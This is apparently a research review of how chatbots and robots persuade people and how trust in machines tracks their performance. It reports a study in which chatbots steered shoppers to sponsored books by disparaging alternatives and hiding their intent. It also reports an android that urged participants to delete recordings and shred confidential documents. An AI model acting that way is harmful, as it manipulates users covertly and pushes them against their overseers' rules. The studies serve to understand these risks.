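People who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more on average than the control group, while those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more. The AI's effect was therefore more than three times as large, though the exact ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The 14.7p difference between the AI and the canvassers is better established, with a confidence interval from 11.3p to 18.1p.

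The AI did better than the canvassers because the share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher and those who donated gave about 13p more.

The AI's effect was also much larger than the 4.9% of a bonus in the petition experiments. The chatbot in those experiments asked for a signature, whereas this one asked for the money itself. The charity and the model were different too, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed. Still, the result qualifies the finding about facts. People may be more likely to act on facts about what their own pound would buy than on facts about how bad a problem is, which may have little effect.

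Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on every persuasive technique the researchers asked about, with the largest gap on helping them form a concrete plan to give. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people who feel convinced may rate everything about the conversation more highly. The experiment did not test the AI writing at human speed and length, the restriction that had removed its lead over elite debaters. It also did not show how the canvassers would have done in person.

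About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants a new £1 and the same choice. They detected no remaining effect of either the AI or the canvassers. A single gift can be enough for a fundraiser, because the money has already arrived, but a political campaign needs a change of opinion to last until polling day.

### Choosing a product

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how far a chatbot could steer 2,012 American e-book readers towards sponsored books. Participants searched a catalogue of about 5,500 real titles and picked one to receive after the study. The software chose a fifth of the books at random to treat as sponsored, so these were no better than the rest on average, and people choosing without any influence would have picked one about 20% of the time.

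| How the software promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Score for spotting the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot argued for sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot argued for them, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
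| Chatbot argued for them and concealed its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column shows the average score across participants. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no promotion.

Moving from a search page to a chat made little difference, and the 4-point gap could be chance. Having the chatbot argue for the sponsored books made a large difference. Five models from different developers had similar effects, so the result does not depend on one unusually persuasive system.

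The models praised the sponsored books in nearly every conversation and also undersold the alternatives. They were 55 percentage points more likely to attach caveats or warnings to an unsponsored book than to a sponsored one, and they often gave the unsponsored books short, flat descriptions. These two tactics predicted participants' choices better than praise did. This is only a correlation, because the models selected their tactics during each conversation. If the tactics did affect choices, a shopper who carefully checked every claim about the recommended book would still miss much of the influence.

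#### Labels and concealment

With the "Sponsored" label and the warning, the share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower, which could be chance. A rough confidence interval runs from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 1, so a moderate benefit is still possible. Even a 12-point fall would leave nearly half of participants choosing a sponsored book. The comparison also depends on the two samples being alike, because Salvi and colleagues ran the labelled version in February, about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with new participants.

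People who had reason to think ChatGPT was politically biased found it less persuasive. Shoppers who know about a sponsor seem less wary, perhaps because a sponsored book can still be a good book. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the label identified the sponsored product but didn't help people recognise the chatbot's arguments as part of the promotion. A shopper may discount the chatbot's praise for a labelled book and still believe its warning about the unlabelled one next to it.

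When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, it made fewer personal appeals and described the other books more fairly. This removed about half of its effect above the 20% baseline, but twice as many people still chose a sponsored book as would have by chance. Only about one participant in seven reported noticing any bias. A company worried about its reputation might accept the smaller effect because so few people notice the bias.

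#### Whether people valued what they chose

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the versions. Salvi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the chatbot had convinced participants, because people who had merely gone along with it would have taken the cash more often.

About two-thirds of participants preferred a single dollar to their book, although the books cost $7.40 on average. Most of them evidently cared little which book they had picked, and such choices are probably easier to steer. People whom the chatbot had steered preferred the dollar at a similar rate to the others, so they were no less attached to their books, but few people in any group were very attached.

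The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three versions where the chatbot had argued for sponsored books, and by 1 point in the search version. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the label from the start.

Salvi and colleagues discovered after the experiment that they could not deliver the e-books, so they paid participants the retail price instead. Participants did not know this when they chose, so it should not have affected their decisions.

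### Following personal advice

People also ask chatbots for advice about their own lives, where the consequences can be larger. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, examined whether people follow such advice in a randomised trial with 2,302 participants (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

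That figure alone is weak evidence of influence. In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, mostly tips about hobbies. The 16-point difference between the groups is also hard to interpret, because advice about sleep and advice about watercolours differ in how useful and easy to follow they are. No group with the same problems received the same suggestions from a friend, or no suggestions at all. Someone who spoke to their manager after GPT-4o told them to may have been planning to anyway. The researchers also relied on people's own accounts, and some may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

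In a cleaner comparison within the trial, the researchers randomly gave the chatbot access to personal information about some of the people with problems, such as their answers to earlier questionnaires. Of the people whose information it had, 77.7% followed its advice, compared with 73.6% of the others. Knowing about a person's situation seemed to make the chatbot's advice slightly more likely to change what they did.

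People followed advice about serious matters nearly as readily as advice about trivial ones. More than 60% reported following the advice even when an automated rating classed the stakes as high or very high. Luettgau and colleagues see this as a sign that people do not adjust how much they rely on advice to the possible consequences.

But reliance should also depend on how likely the advice is to be wrong. The researchers reviewed the messages that their safety filter had flagged and judged that only 0.09% of everything the model wrote might have been harmful. The filter blocked those messages before participants saw them. If nearly all the advice was sound, following it on serious matters was not necessarily overtrust. The danger would come from a chatbot that gives equally confident advice but is wrong more often when the stakes are high. This trial could not show how people would respond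 to such a chatbot.

Some evidence suggests that people don't accept AI advice entirely uncritically. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on moral advice from AI in which few people adopted advice that came with bad reasons. This protects people only when the reasons given for bad advice look bad to them.

Following the advice did not make people better off than chatting about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who said they followed the advice improved more than those who did not, but the same was true of people who followed tips about hobbies. People who are ready to make a change may be more likely to act on a suggestion and to feel better a few weeks later, whatever the suggestion. The trial also found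 no sign of hidden harm to a minority. Between 6% and 8% of people in each group moved into the clinical range for depression or anxiety.

One 20-minute conversation may be too little to improve anyone's life, but a longer experiment, concerned more with companionship than advice, had similar results. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports on people who talked for a month with chatbots that either sought or avoided a personal relationship with them. The relationship-seeking chatbots made people feel slightly better in the moment but had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health. The fact that people act on a chatbot's advice or enjoy talking to it is therefore poor evidence that it helps them.

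### Small stakes and paid attention

The actions that researchers observed directly all took little time or money. Signing a petition takes a minute or two, the donations came out of a bonus participants had just been given, and the e-book was free. The advice trial dealt with more serious decisions, but nobody checked what people had done. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues point out that the effects may not extend to more demanding behaviour, such as getting vaccinated or changing one's diet. It would be especially unsafe to assume that conversations that produce 20 more signatures per 100 people would also produce 20 more votes.

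The shopping experiment also made resistance harder because Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere. Someone spending their own money on a laptop could read independent reviews and would have more reason to do so.

As in the opinion experiments, the researchers paid people to take part, but a campaign using a chatbot on the public would first have to get people to reply. Suppose it messages 1,000 people and 10 are willing to talk for seven minutes. If the chatbot raises signing among those 10 by 19.7 percentage points, the campaign gains about two signatures. Doubling the number who reply would help as much as doubling the chatbot's persuasive power. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly point out that, for online content in general, the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than its persuasiveness.

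A campaign might get around this problem by contacting its existing sympathisers, who are probably more willing to talk than strangers or opponents. Most of the extra petition signatures came from people who already agreed.

In shopping and personal advice, people often start the conversation themselves. Salvi and colleagues cite estimates that 30% to 45% of American consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products. According to Luettgau and colleagues, up to a fifth of people who use language models regularly ask them for personal advice. A company that wanted to influence these users would not have to persuade them to talk to a chatbot.

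## Laboratory studies of robots that speak

The chatbots in the policy and petition experiments could only type. A robot in the same room also has a voice, a face and a body, which might make its words more influential. The cleanest test would be to randomly assign people to receive the same script from a robot, a loudspeaker or a screen, or to receive no message. In most of the experiments described here, researchers instead put a robot next to someone who is doing a task, have it speak, and compare the result with what people do alone or when the robot says something else.

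### A robot that comments on risk

Several of these experiments use the balloon analogue risk task, a standard laboratory measure of risk-taking. The player inflates a balloon on a computer screen by pressing a key, and each pump adds a penny to a temporary bank. The player can collect the money at any time and move on to the next balloon, but loses it if the balloon bursts first. Each balloon bursts at a random point, up to 128 pumps, and players don't know the odds.

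Someone who always stops after 30 pumps collects on 77% of balloons and earns an average of 23p per balloon. Someone who always stops after 64 loses half the balloons but earns an average of 32p, the most any fixed stopping point can achieve. Average earnings fall beyond 64 pumps because more money is lost to bursts than is gained from the extra pumps.

Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues (2021), in *The Robot Made Me Do It*, had 180 students play 30 balloons each and paid them their winnings. Some played alone, while others played beside Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, which gave the instructions and then either stayed silent or encouraged them. The encouraging robot made remarks such as "Why did you stop pumping?" when a student collected before 50 pumps or a balloon burst.

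In *Robots to the rescue*, Gummerum, Hanoch and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with 172 students. This time, the robot either encouraged them or discouraged them with remarks such as "I think you are risking too much". The table converts both sets of results into percentages.

| Study | What the robot did | Pumps, compared with playing alone | Winnings, compared with playing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
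| Hanoch and colleagues | Stayed silent | About the same | About the same |
| Hanoch and colleagues | Encouraged | 19% more | 20% more |
| Gummerum and colleagues | Encouraged | 4% fewer, possibly chance | 6% less, possibly chance |
| Gummerum and colleagues | Discouraged | 37% fewer | 36% less |

The silent robot barely changed how people played, so a body alone was not enough to influence them. The study cannot show whether the remarks would have had an effect without the robot's body, because no group received the same remarks from a screen or a loudspeaker.

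In this game, encouraging risk was helpful and discouraging it was harmful, although the word "risk" suggests the opposite. The encouraging robot objected when people stopped before 50 pumps. The best stopping point was 64, so its advice was good on average. The discouraging robot cost people more than a third of their winnings. Students followed its bad advice although it had no record of being right, and they could not easily tell that it was wrong.

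Students who liked the discouraging robot more also pumped less, possibly because a likeable robot is more influential. But the result was of borderline statistical significance, and students rated the robot after the game, so those who had gone along with it may have rated it more kindly.

#### Why the two studies differ on encouragement

The 2021 study was less precise than it appears. Its statistical model treated each pump as an independent event, although a bold student pumps a lot on every balloon. Gummerum and colleagues corrected for this, and their margin of error was about six times as large. With a similar margin, the 19% increase in 2021 could be from about 5% to 33%. The effect would probably still be real, because the encouraged students also earned clearly more, and that comparison did not use the same model. But the later study's confidence interval runs from a fall of 14%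 to a rise of 8%, so the difference between the two estimates is still hard to explain by chance alone.

Gummerum and colleagues suggest that their groups may have differed from the start. Students who played alone rated themselves as more willing to take risks, which could hide an effect of encouragement. By the study's estimate, however, a difference of that size goes with only about 3% more pumps. The students also rated themselves after the game, and in the 2021 study those who played alone again gave the highest ratings. Playing beside a robot may therefore have made people see themselves as more cautious.

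The behaviour of the students who played alone offers a better explanation. In the 2021 study, they typically cut back by 19% after a burst, while the encouraged students did not. Hanoch and colleagues conclude that encouragement overrode what students learned from a burst. In the later study, students who played alone did not cut back after a burst, so there was less caution for encouragement to overcome. The 2021 robot also spoke after bursts, when a player might lose confidence, whereas the later paper describes only remarks made when a student tried to collect.

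The payment may also have mattered, because the later study gave students raffle tickets for £10 vouchers instead of cash. With less at stake, they may have had little reason to keep pressing a key when a robot urged them on, and a good excuse to stop when it urged caution. Students whom the robot discouraged made about 13 fewer pumps per balloon than those it encouraged, which saved them nearly 400 key presses in all. Neither study tested this explanation.

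Other work gives some support to the idea that discouragement is more dependable than encouragement. In *Virtual agents and risk-taking behavior in adolescence*, Gummerum and colleagues used on-screen characters instead of a physical robot. They report that discouragement from these characters reduced risk-taking, while encouragement had no significant effect. *Customisation's impact on strengthening affective bonds and decision-making with socially assistive robots* found that 56 people played differently when a robot advised them. But they had always played a round without the robot first, so practice could explain the change.

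### Group pressure from robots

In the balloon game, nobody can see the right answer, so a player has some reason to treat a robot's comment as information. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch studied how a group influences people who can easily see the right answer. He asked them which of three lines was the same length as a fourth, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer aloud. People went along with the actors about a third of the time. Psychologists call this normative conformity, which means following a group in order to fit in.

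Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, repeated the experiment with three small humanoid robots in place of the actors. Twenty adults answered alone, 20 answered after three human actors and 20 answered after the robots. The actors and robots gave the wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds.

The human actors reduced the odds of a correct answer by about four-fifths in those rounds, while the robots had no detectable effect. The experiment had only 20 adults in each group, so it could have missed a modest effect. The data are compatible with the robots reducing the odds by up to about 37%, but not with the robots being as influential as the human actors.

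Children responded differently in a study by Vollmer and colleagues. The study tested 43 children aged seven to nine, about half of them with the robots. The children tested with the robots made more mistakes than those who answered alone, but only in the rounds where the robots were wrong, so distraction alone does not explain the mistakes. When these children were wrong, they gave the robots' answer 74% of the time, compared with about half the time if they had chosen at random between the two wrong lines.

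It is not clear why the children conformed. They may have wanted to fit in with the robots, or they may have assumed that robots brought in by an adult must be right. Vollmer and colleagues point out that the second explanation would still be a form of social pressure, with the robots acting as proxies for their owners. The experiment did not include a group of children tested with other children instead of robots, so it cannot show whether robots influence children as much as classmates do.

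The adult result is evidence against the claim that everyone automatically treats machines as people. Heyselaar's failed attempt to repeat the politeness experiment had also weakened that claim. But Gummerum and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Xu and Lombard in which adults did conform to a majority of robots that gave a wrong answer. The robots' size may matter, since adults may not see a group of small robots as their peers.

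Uncertainty about the answer might explain why adults followed a robot in the balloon game but not in the line test, though one earlier experiment counts against this explanation. Vollmer and colleagues report that Brandstetter's team tested adults with four robots on both clear and ambiguous lines, and the robots did not influence them on either. The balloon game also differed in that the robot spoke directly to the player about the player's own decision, while the robots in the line tests only announced their answers.

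### Orders from a lifelike android

Aroyo's "Wicked Professor" experiment, described in *Bringing Human Robot Interaction towards Trust and Social Engineering*, tested whether people would obey improper orders from a robot. The robot was an android built to look like Hiroshi Ishiguro, a well-known Japanese professor. Before coming to the laboratory, participants saw videos and articles about Ishiguro's achievements. They believed their job was to judge how well the android could teach.

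The requests gradually became stranger. The android asked participants to sit down and pour some water, then to do 30 push-ups, then to take a deck of cards that belonged to another professor. It asked for a selfie, although signs in the room banned photographs. Finally, it said that it would get into trouble and asked for help hiding the evidence. It wanted participants to go behind a curtain that the experimenter had told them not to pass, unlock a computer, delete recordings of the session and shred documents marked confidential. If someone did not comply, the android gave a reason, and if that failed, it begged.

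Aroyo scored obedience from 0 to 100%, with full marks for complying at once and less for each time the android had to repeat itself. The average was 90.1% for requests that participants considered appropriate and 74.9% for those they considered inappropriate. The score combines how many people obeyed with how quickly they did, so 74.9% is not the share who obeyed. It still indicates high compliance, including with requests that went against the experimenter's explicit instructions.

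*Will People Morally Crack under the Authority of a Famous Wicked Robot?* (Rea, Sciutti and Sandini, 2018) concludes from the experiment that a robot's authority can push people into improper acts, but the experiment cannot establish that authority was the reason. The analysis included only 16 people, all of whom met the same android. There was no comparison with a human, an ordinary-looking robot or a written note, so we cannot tell how much the professor's face or reputation contributed. The begging may have mattered more than either. A hidden experimenter also chose the android's lines, so the results show how people respond to a robot that only appears to act independently.

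Participants may also have guessed that a university would not let its android destroy anything important. If so, shredding the documents would have seemed like part of a game. Their ratings of the requests don't show whether they thought this, because they gave the ratings after the experimenter had explained the study's real purpose. Learning that the study was about improper requests may have made them judge the shredding more harshly than they had at the time.

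Other research suggests that authority does not always help a robot. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that two University of Toronto researchers found people were more likely to trust a robot's help when it assisted a person in charge than when it was in charge itself. Aroyo cites an experiment by Sembroski's team in which people followed a robot's unimportant requests but not its important ones, such as those about medical diagnosis. The android's authority may have worked partly because it came from a real person whom participants had learned to respect. It did not come from the android's own performance, whereas the robot in the same thesis's treasure hunt built up trust during the game and then exploited it.

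### A robot that asks people to stand up

Much of the practical interest in persuasive robots concerns health. Researchers have tried robots as coaches and counsellors, and have had them appeal to people's social feelings. *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (Xu, van der Horst and colleagues, 2025) compared such an appeal with health information.

Each of 135 participants sat on a sofa and played a guessing game for about ten minutes with Misty, a robot 36 centimetres tall with large eyes and a child's voice. Misty then announced a five-minute break and asked them to stand up and walk around. Half of them heard an appeal to their relationship with the robot, such as "It would make me happy if you could stand up". The others heard that research shows active breaks are good for health. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot, and a camera recorded how long people stayed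 on their feet.

| | Appeal to the relationship | Health information |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on their feet, out of 307 seconds | 207 seconds | 164 seconds |
| Stayed on their feet for the whole break | 25 of 68 people | 12 of 67 people |
| Never stood up | 4 of 68 people | 7 of 67 people |

The relationship appeal kept people standing for 43 seconds longer on average. Nearly everyone stood up, so the appeal had no detectable effect on whether they did. Giving facts also produced the fewest signatures in the petition experiments. A person who already knows that sitting too long is unhealthy may learn nothing from hearing it again, but may still be willing to do something to please the robot.

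Part of the difference could come from Misty's face rather than its words, because it looked slightly concerned when it made the relationship appeal and neutral when it gave health information. The experiment also had no group that received no request. After ten minutes on a sofa with no phone and nothing to do, some people would have stood up anyway. The 43 seconds is therefore the difference between the two messages, and the effect of either one compared with no request could be larger or smaller.

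#### The second session

The researchers hoped that people would grow closer to the robot over time and become easier to persuade. In the first half of the study, 66 participants came back after a week, played a similar game and heard a similar request. They stood for about 59 seconds less than the first time, and the number who never stood up rose from 5 to 18. Their attachment to the robot did not increase, so the researchers dropped the second session for everyone else.

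Xu and colleagues suggest that the novelty had worn off. In the first session, people may have stood up partly to see what the robot would do, and by the second they knew that it would not react. Another possibility is that people are politer to strangers. Both explanations imply that single-session experiments overestimate how much a robot would influence someone who lives with it. But two sessions are too few to show where the decline would stop, and a robot that repeats nearly the same request is a poor stand-in for one that learns what works with its owner.

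The experiment also gives little information about trust based on a robot's performance, because Misty guessed correctly in six of the eight rounds in the first session with every participant. The researchers would have had to vary the number of correct guesses to find out whether a better record makes a request more persuasive.

### Comparing a body, a voice and text

Some evidence suggests people respond differently to a robot in the room than to one on a screen. In an earlier online study by Xu's team, people watched videos of a robot making the two kinds of appeal. The relationship appeal was less effective than health information at making them intend to be more active, and they found it less appropriate. With the robot in the room, the relationship appeal was more effective, and people found both appeals equally appropriate.

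The robot's presence is only one of several differences between the studies that could have reversed the result. The people who watched videos had not played a game with the robot, had not necessarily been sitting for long, and saw several appeals in a row, which made the emotional ones stand out. They also reported what they intended to do, while the laboratory study measured what people did.

A body also lets a robot send signals that a chatbot on a screen cannot, such as touch. Gummerum and colleagues cite an experiment by Ren and Belpaeme (2022) in which touch between the player and the robot increased risk-taking in the balloon game beyond the effect of encouragement. But the on-screen characters that discouraged risk-taking in adolescents had no physical presence, so discouragement at least does not depend on a body.

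More direct comparisons of robots, voice and text may measure engagement rather than persuasion. *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots* (Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Kim's team in which robots engaged people in conversation better than voice or text alone. More engaged people may talk for longer and so hear more arguments, but they may also enjoy the conversation without changing their minds. In the text experiments, persuasion depended more on how much information people received than on how much they liked the chat.

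#### Robots that use language models

Most of the robots described so far followed a script, so they could not answer unforeseen objections. Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues connected Pepper to GPT-4 Turbo so that it could argue freely. Participants divided 100 Swiss francs among three fictional charities, school lessons among five subjects, and the weight of a meal among five kinds of ingredient. Each time, the robot argued for the option the participant had given the least to, and the participant could then change the division. This method can detect smaller effects of persuasion than a yes-or-no choice can.

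Only 12 people took part, too few for a statistical estimate of how persuasive the robot was. In interviews, they generally described it as competent and friendly, and they responded well to polite suggestions that came with reasons. They also wanted arguments that fitted their own situation better.

A larger experiment, *Knowledge is power?* (Vonschallen, Thür and colleagues, 2026), used the same kind of task without a physical robot. Its 113 participants discussed fitness, nutrition and investment with an adviser on a screen. The results partly supported the idea that information about the topic or the user made the adviser more persuasive. Giving the adviser a personality had no significant effect. The researchers had excluded 47 of the original 160 participants, mostly for not interacting with the adviser, and they describe the findings as preliminary. The experiment also cannot show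 what Pepper's body adds, because its participants and topics differed from those in the robot study.

#### Speech is slow

A talking robot might have less of an advantage over human persuaders than a chatbot does, because the chatbot's lead over elite debaters depended on writing long replies fast. At a typical speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a robot would need two minutes to say one of the chatbot's 294-word replies. Six or seven such replies would take about 13 minutes, nearly as long as the whole typed conversation, which included the time the other person spent reading and writing.

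Few people would sit through a series of two-minute speeches, so a robot would probably have to speak in shorter turns and make fewer of the factual claims that seem to persuade people. Pepper was also at a disadvantage because it paused for about three seconds before each reply, could not listen while speaking and did not notice interruptions.

This is an inference from the text experiments, and none of the robot studies described here tested it. Speech could also help a robot persuade, because a spoken conversation could fit in more exchanges than a typed one. Saying 55 words takes about 22 seconds, while the debaters needed about a minute and a half to write that many. Human persuaders would gain just as much from the extra exchanges, because they can speak as fast as a robot. If speed and length are the main reasons for the chatbot's lead, that lead should shrink when both sides have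 to talk. A robot might still have more relevant facts available than its human rival, and listeners cannot skim past an argument as easily as readers can.

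## Operator studies: how trust follows a robot's performance

In most of the experiments with speaking robots, the robot had the same record with every participant or no record at all, so the results provide little evidence about how performance affects trust. In operator studies, researchers decide when a machine works and when it fails, then measure how people's trust in it and use of it change.

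### Running a simulated dairy

The classic experiments used a computer simulation of a milk pasteurisation plant. Operators could leave the pumps on automatic control or adjust them by hand. In some versions, a pump responded inaccurately or its display gave wrong readings. In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) found that operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. With a few exceptions, trust otherwise changed little as operators gained experience.

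Lee and Moray (1992) used a similar plant to track trust from trial to trial. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the procedure. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, each of which they could run by hand or leave on automatic. They completed 60 trials over three days, including ten for training, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each. Trust rose slightly while the pumps worked, but dropped sharply after trials 26 and 40, when a pump failed to respond accurately.

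In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024), the pump failed for a single trial on one day and for every trial on another. Both faults affected trust over several trials, so one good trial was not enough to restore it.

Later work confirms that trust can recover after a fault, but raises doubts about how much faults affect it. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt Muir and Moray's simulated pasteurisation plant and tested 12 male students, then ran further experiments on driving and with engineering students. Trust fell after a fault but recovered once the machine ran without errors. In the pasteurisation tasks, however, faults had relatively small effects on trust. She suggests that people pay most attention to failures that could be dangerous, and the faults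 in the simulated plant put nobody in danger.

The replication also changed the account of how trust begins. Muir and Moray had concluded that trust in a machine rests first on faith, then on dependability and finally on predictability. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) found that dependability, not faith, best predicted overall trust.

Lee and Moray told participants that they would be assessing the plant's performance, and listed trust as one of the criteria. Dekarske and colleagues point out that this wording of the questions may have encouraged people to base their trust ratings on how well the plant was running, which could have strengthened the link between trust and performance in the experiment.

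### An equation for trust

Lee and Moray summarised their results in a time-series model, a formula that predicts each trust rating partly from the one before:

$$\text{Trust}(t) = \phi_1\,\text{Trust}(t-1) + A_1\,\text{Performance}(t) + A_1\phi_2\,\text{Performance}(t-1) + A_2\,\text{Fault}(t) + A_2\phi_3\,\text{Fault}(t-1) + a(t)$$

Here *t* is the trial number, and φ₁ determines how much trust carries over from the previous trial. Performance is the plant's output, and Fault records whether a pump failed. A₁ and A₂ determine how strongly output and faults affect trust, while φ₂ and φ₃ let the previous trial's output and faults also affect it. The last term, *a*(*t*), is random variation that the model does not explain.

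The formula produces a sudden drop in trust when a fault occurs, a gradual recovery after it ends, and a deeper loss if it persists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that φ₁ is 0.6, a fault directly lowers trust by 3 points, and nothing else changes. After a fault that lasts one trial, trust is 3 points below its usual level, then 1.8, 1.1 and 0.6 points below on the next three trials. If the fault continues instead, the loss grows from 3 points to 4.8 and then 5.9, and eventually levels off at 7.5.

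The model has a separate term for faults, so it can also represent Muir and Moray's finding that a fault lowers trust even when the plant's output does not suffer. The more recent *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) uses a more flexible model that switches between several linear equations, so that good and bad performance can change trust by different amounts.

Dekarske and colleagues tested whether including past experience improves predictions of trust. They asked 80 people to search a hidden grid for unusual circles alongside a software agent. The agent came in three colours, and depending on its colour it reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the circles it had found. A model that took the order of events into account was moderately better at predicting the next trust rating than one that did not, and it worked best for the group in which the agent's capability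 changed from trial to trial. This suggests that people's recent experience with one agent affected their trust in the next, even though they could tell the agents apart by colour.

An earlier analysis of the same kind of task found that people also gave higher trust ratings to agents whose search pattern was easier to understand. This fits Lee and See's view that people base trust on how a machine works as well as on its results.

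### From trust to use

An operator who trusts a controller may still prefer to do the job by hand. Lee's (1992) doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, used four experiments on the pasteurisation plant to examine how operators divided the work between themselves and three automatic controllers. A time-series model based on trust and self-confidence, combined with each operator's general leaning towards automatic or manual control, explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in operators' use of the controllers.

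Variance measures how widely values spread around their average. If the model explains 60.9% of the variance, its typical error is about 63% as large as the error from always guessing the average. At 86.5%, the typical error is about 37% as large. These are good predictions for human behaviour, and the model also worked in another experiment with different faults.

The figures do not measure how much trust alone contributed. If an operator nearly always prefers manual control, we can predict their choices without knowing how much they trust the pumps on a particular trial, and the individual biases capture such habits. Lee found that these biases matched operators' general attitudes to automation. Changes in self-confidence can also alter how much operators use automation while their trust stays the same, as when an operator gets better at running a pump by hand.

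The experiments provide stronger evidence about the effects of faults than about the effects of trust. The researchers controlled the faults, so they could observe what followed each one. They could not set trust directly, and a fault might change both an operator's trust rating and their use of the pump without the change in trust causing the change in use.

### When a mobile robot becomes unreliable

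Mobile robots work in settings that are less predictable than a processing plant. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, therefore studied people operating a real robot on a slalom course. The robot could steer itself or share control with the operator. To make people use the autonomous mode, the researchers kept them busy with a second task.

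The autonomous mode became unreliable at preset places on the course. After each wrong turn, participants heard an audio message with the number of wrong turns so far and the penalties. Drops in reliability affected participants' trust and how often and when they switched modes.

In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues analysed 400 of these switches. People switched most when the drop came in the middle of a run, with 181 switches compared with 125 when it came early. Only 39 switches were responses to a warning, so people mostly changed modes without waiting for an announced error.

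It is uncertain whether people react more slowly to early failures. The original analysis found that people took twice as long to leave the autonomous mode after a drop in the middle of the run as after an early one. Kaniarasu and colleagues looked only at switches prompted by a warning and found the slowest reactions after early drops. The disagreement may be due to their small sample, which had at most 39 such switches, or to the different selection of switches.

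#### What a final questionnaire misses

Most experiments measure trust once, at the end. *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) tracked it during the run and found that final questionnaires missed losses of trust caused by early failures. Suppose an operator's trust falls from 7 to 3 in the second minute of a ten-minute run and returns to 7 by the end. A final rating of 7 would suggest that the failure had no effect, although the operator may have spent half the run doing work the robot could have done.

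This problem makes it harder to tell whether early failures do more damage. *The role of successful human-robot interaction on trust* (2021) summarises Desai's work as showing that they do. But in *A Three-Layered Framework for Estimating Human Trust in Robots During Repeated Interactions*, Alzahrani, Robinson and Ahmad cite a study by Rossi's team in which errors at either the beginning or the end were associated with a loss of trust in a companion robot. After an early failure, trust has more time to stay low, but also more time to recover before the researcher asks about it.

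The 2013 experiment also found that trust has inertia, meaning that it lags behind changes in reliability. The carry-over term in Lee and Moray's equation describes the same tendency. Inertia is useful because it keeps the operator from abandoning a good robot after a single mistake, but it is harmful when the robot has become permanently worse, because the operator goes on trusting it for a while.

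Desai and colleagues also gave participants feedback about the robot's confidence in its own performance. The feedback changed how people divided control between themselves and the robot, independently of their trust. A simple signal from a machine can therefore change how much people rely on it even if their attitude to it stays the same.

#### Trust and the operator's own actions

In the 2012 experiment, participants' trust was more strongly related to their own actions than to the robot's performance, which suggests that trust does not simply follow reliability. When a person and a robot share control, the person may find it hard to tell who caused a mistake, and someone struggling with the task may also think less of the robot. The finding comes from a regression analysis, which measures associations, so it does not establish whether the trust or the actions came first.

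Trust and use could move in opposite directions. Among participants who switched modes because of a warning, those who let more warnings accumulate before switching reported less trust in the robot (correlation −0.40) but spent more time in its autonomous mode (correlation 0.42). Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that people who could not distinguish the robot's errors from their own settled for the easier method of control. People who used the autonomous mode more may instead have trusted the robot less because they saw it fail more. They may have had little choice but to use that mode, because the second task kept them busy.

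### Why failures seem to count for more

Faults in the dairy were rare, which makes it hard to compare the effect of one failure with that of one success. Yang and colleagues cite several earlier experiments, including their own from 2017, as evidence that trust increases after successes and decreases after failures. In later work, the team concluded that an average person's trust stabilises over repeated interactions with the same automation, and built a model of trust based on the Beta distribution.

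The team's 2021 experiment made failures more frequent. In it, 75 participants took a memory test with an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the participant. Each participant studied 150 pictures, then completed 40 trials of picking which of two pictures they had seen before. On each trial, they gave their own answer, received the aid's recommendation, gave a final answer and learned whether it was correct. Then they rated their trust in the aid.

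A failure by the aid changed trust more than a success did. This is not necessarily a bias against machines, because someone who kept a running average would react similarly. In the basic equation that Alzahrani and colleagues build on, trust moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest experience. Suppose trust is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, a success counts as 1, a failure counts as 0, and the fraction is one-tenth. A success raises trust to 0.91, while a failure lowers it to 0.81. The failure has nine times the effect because it was further from what the person expected.

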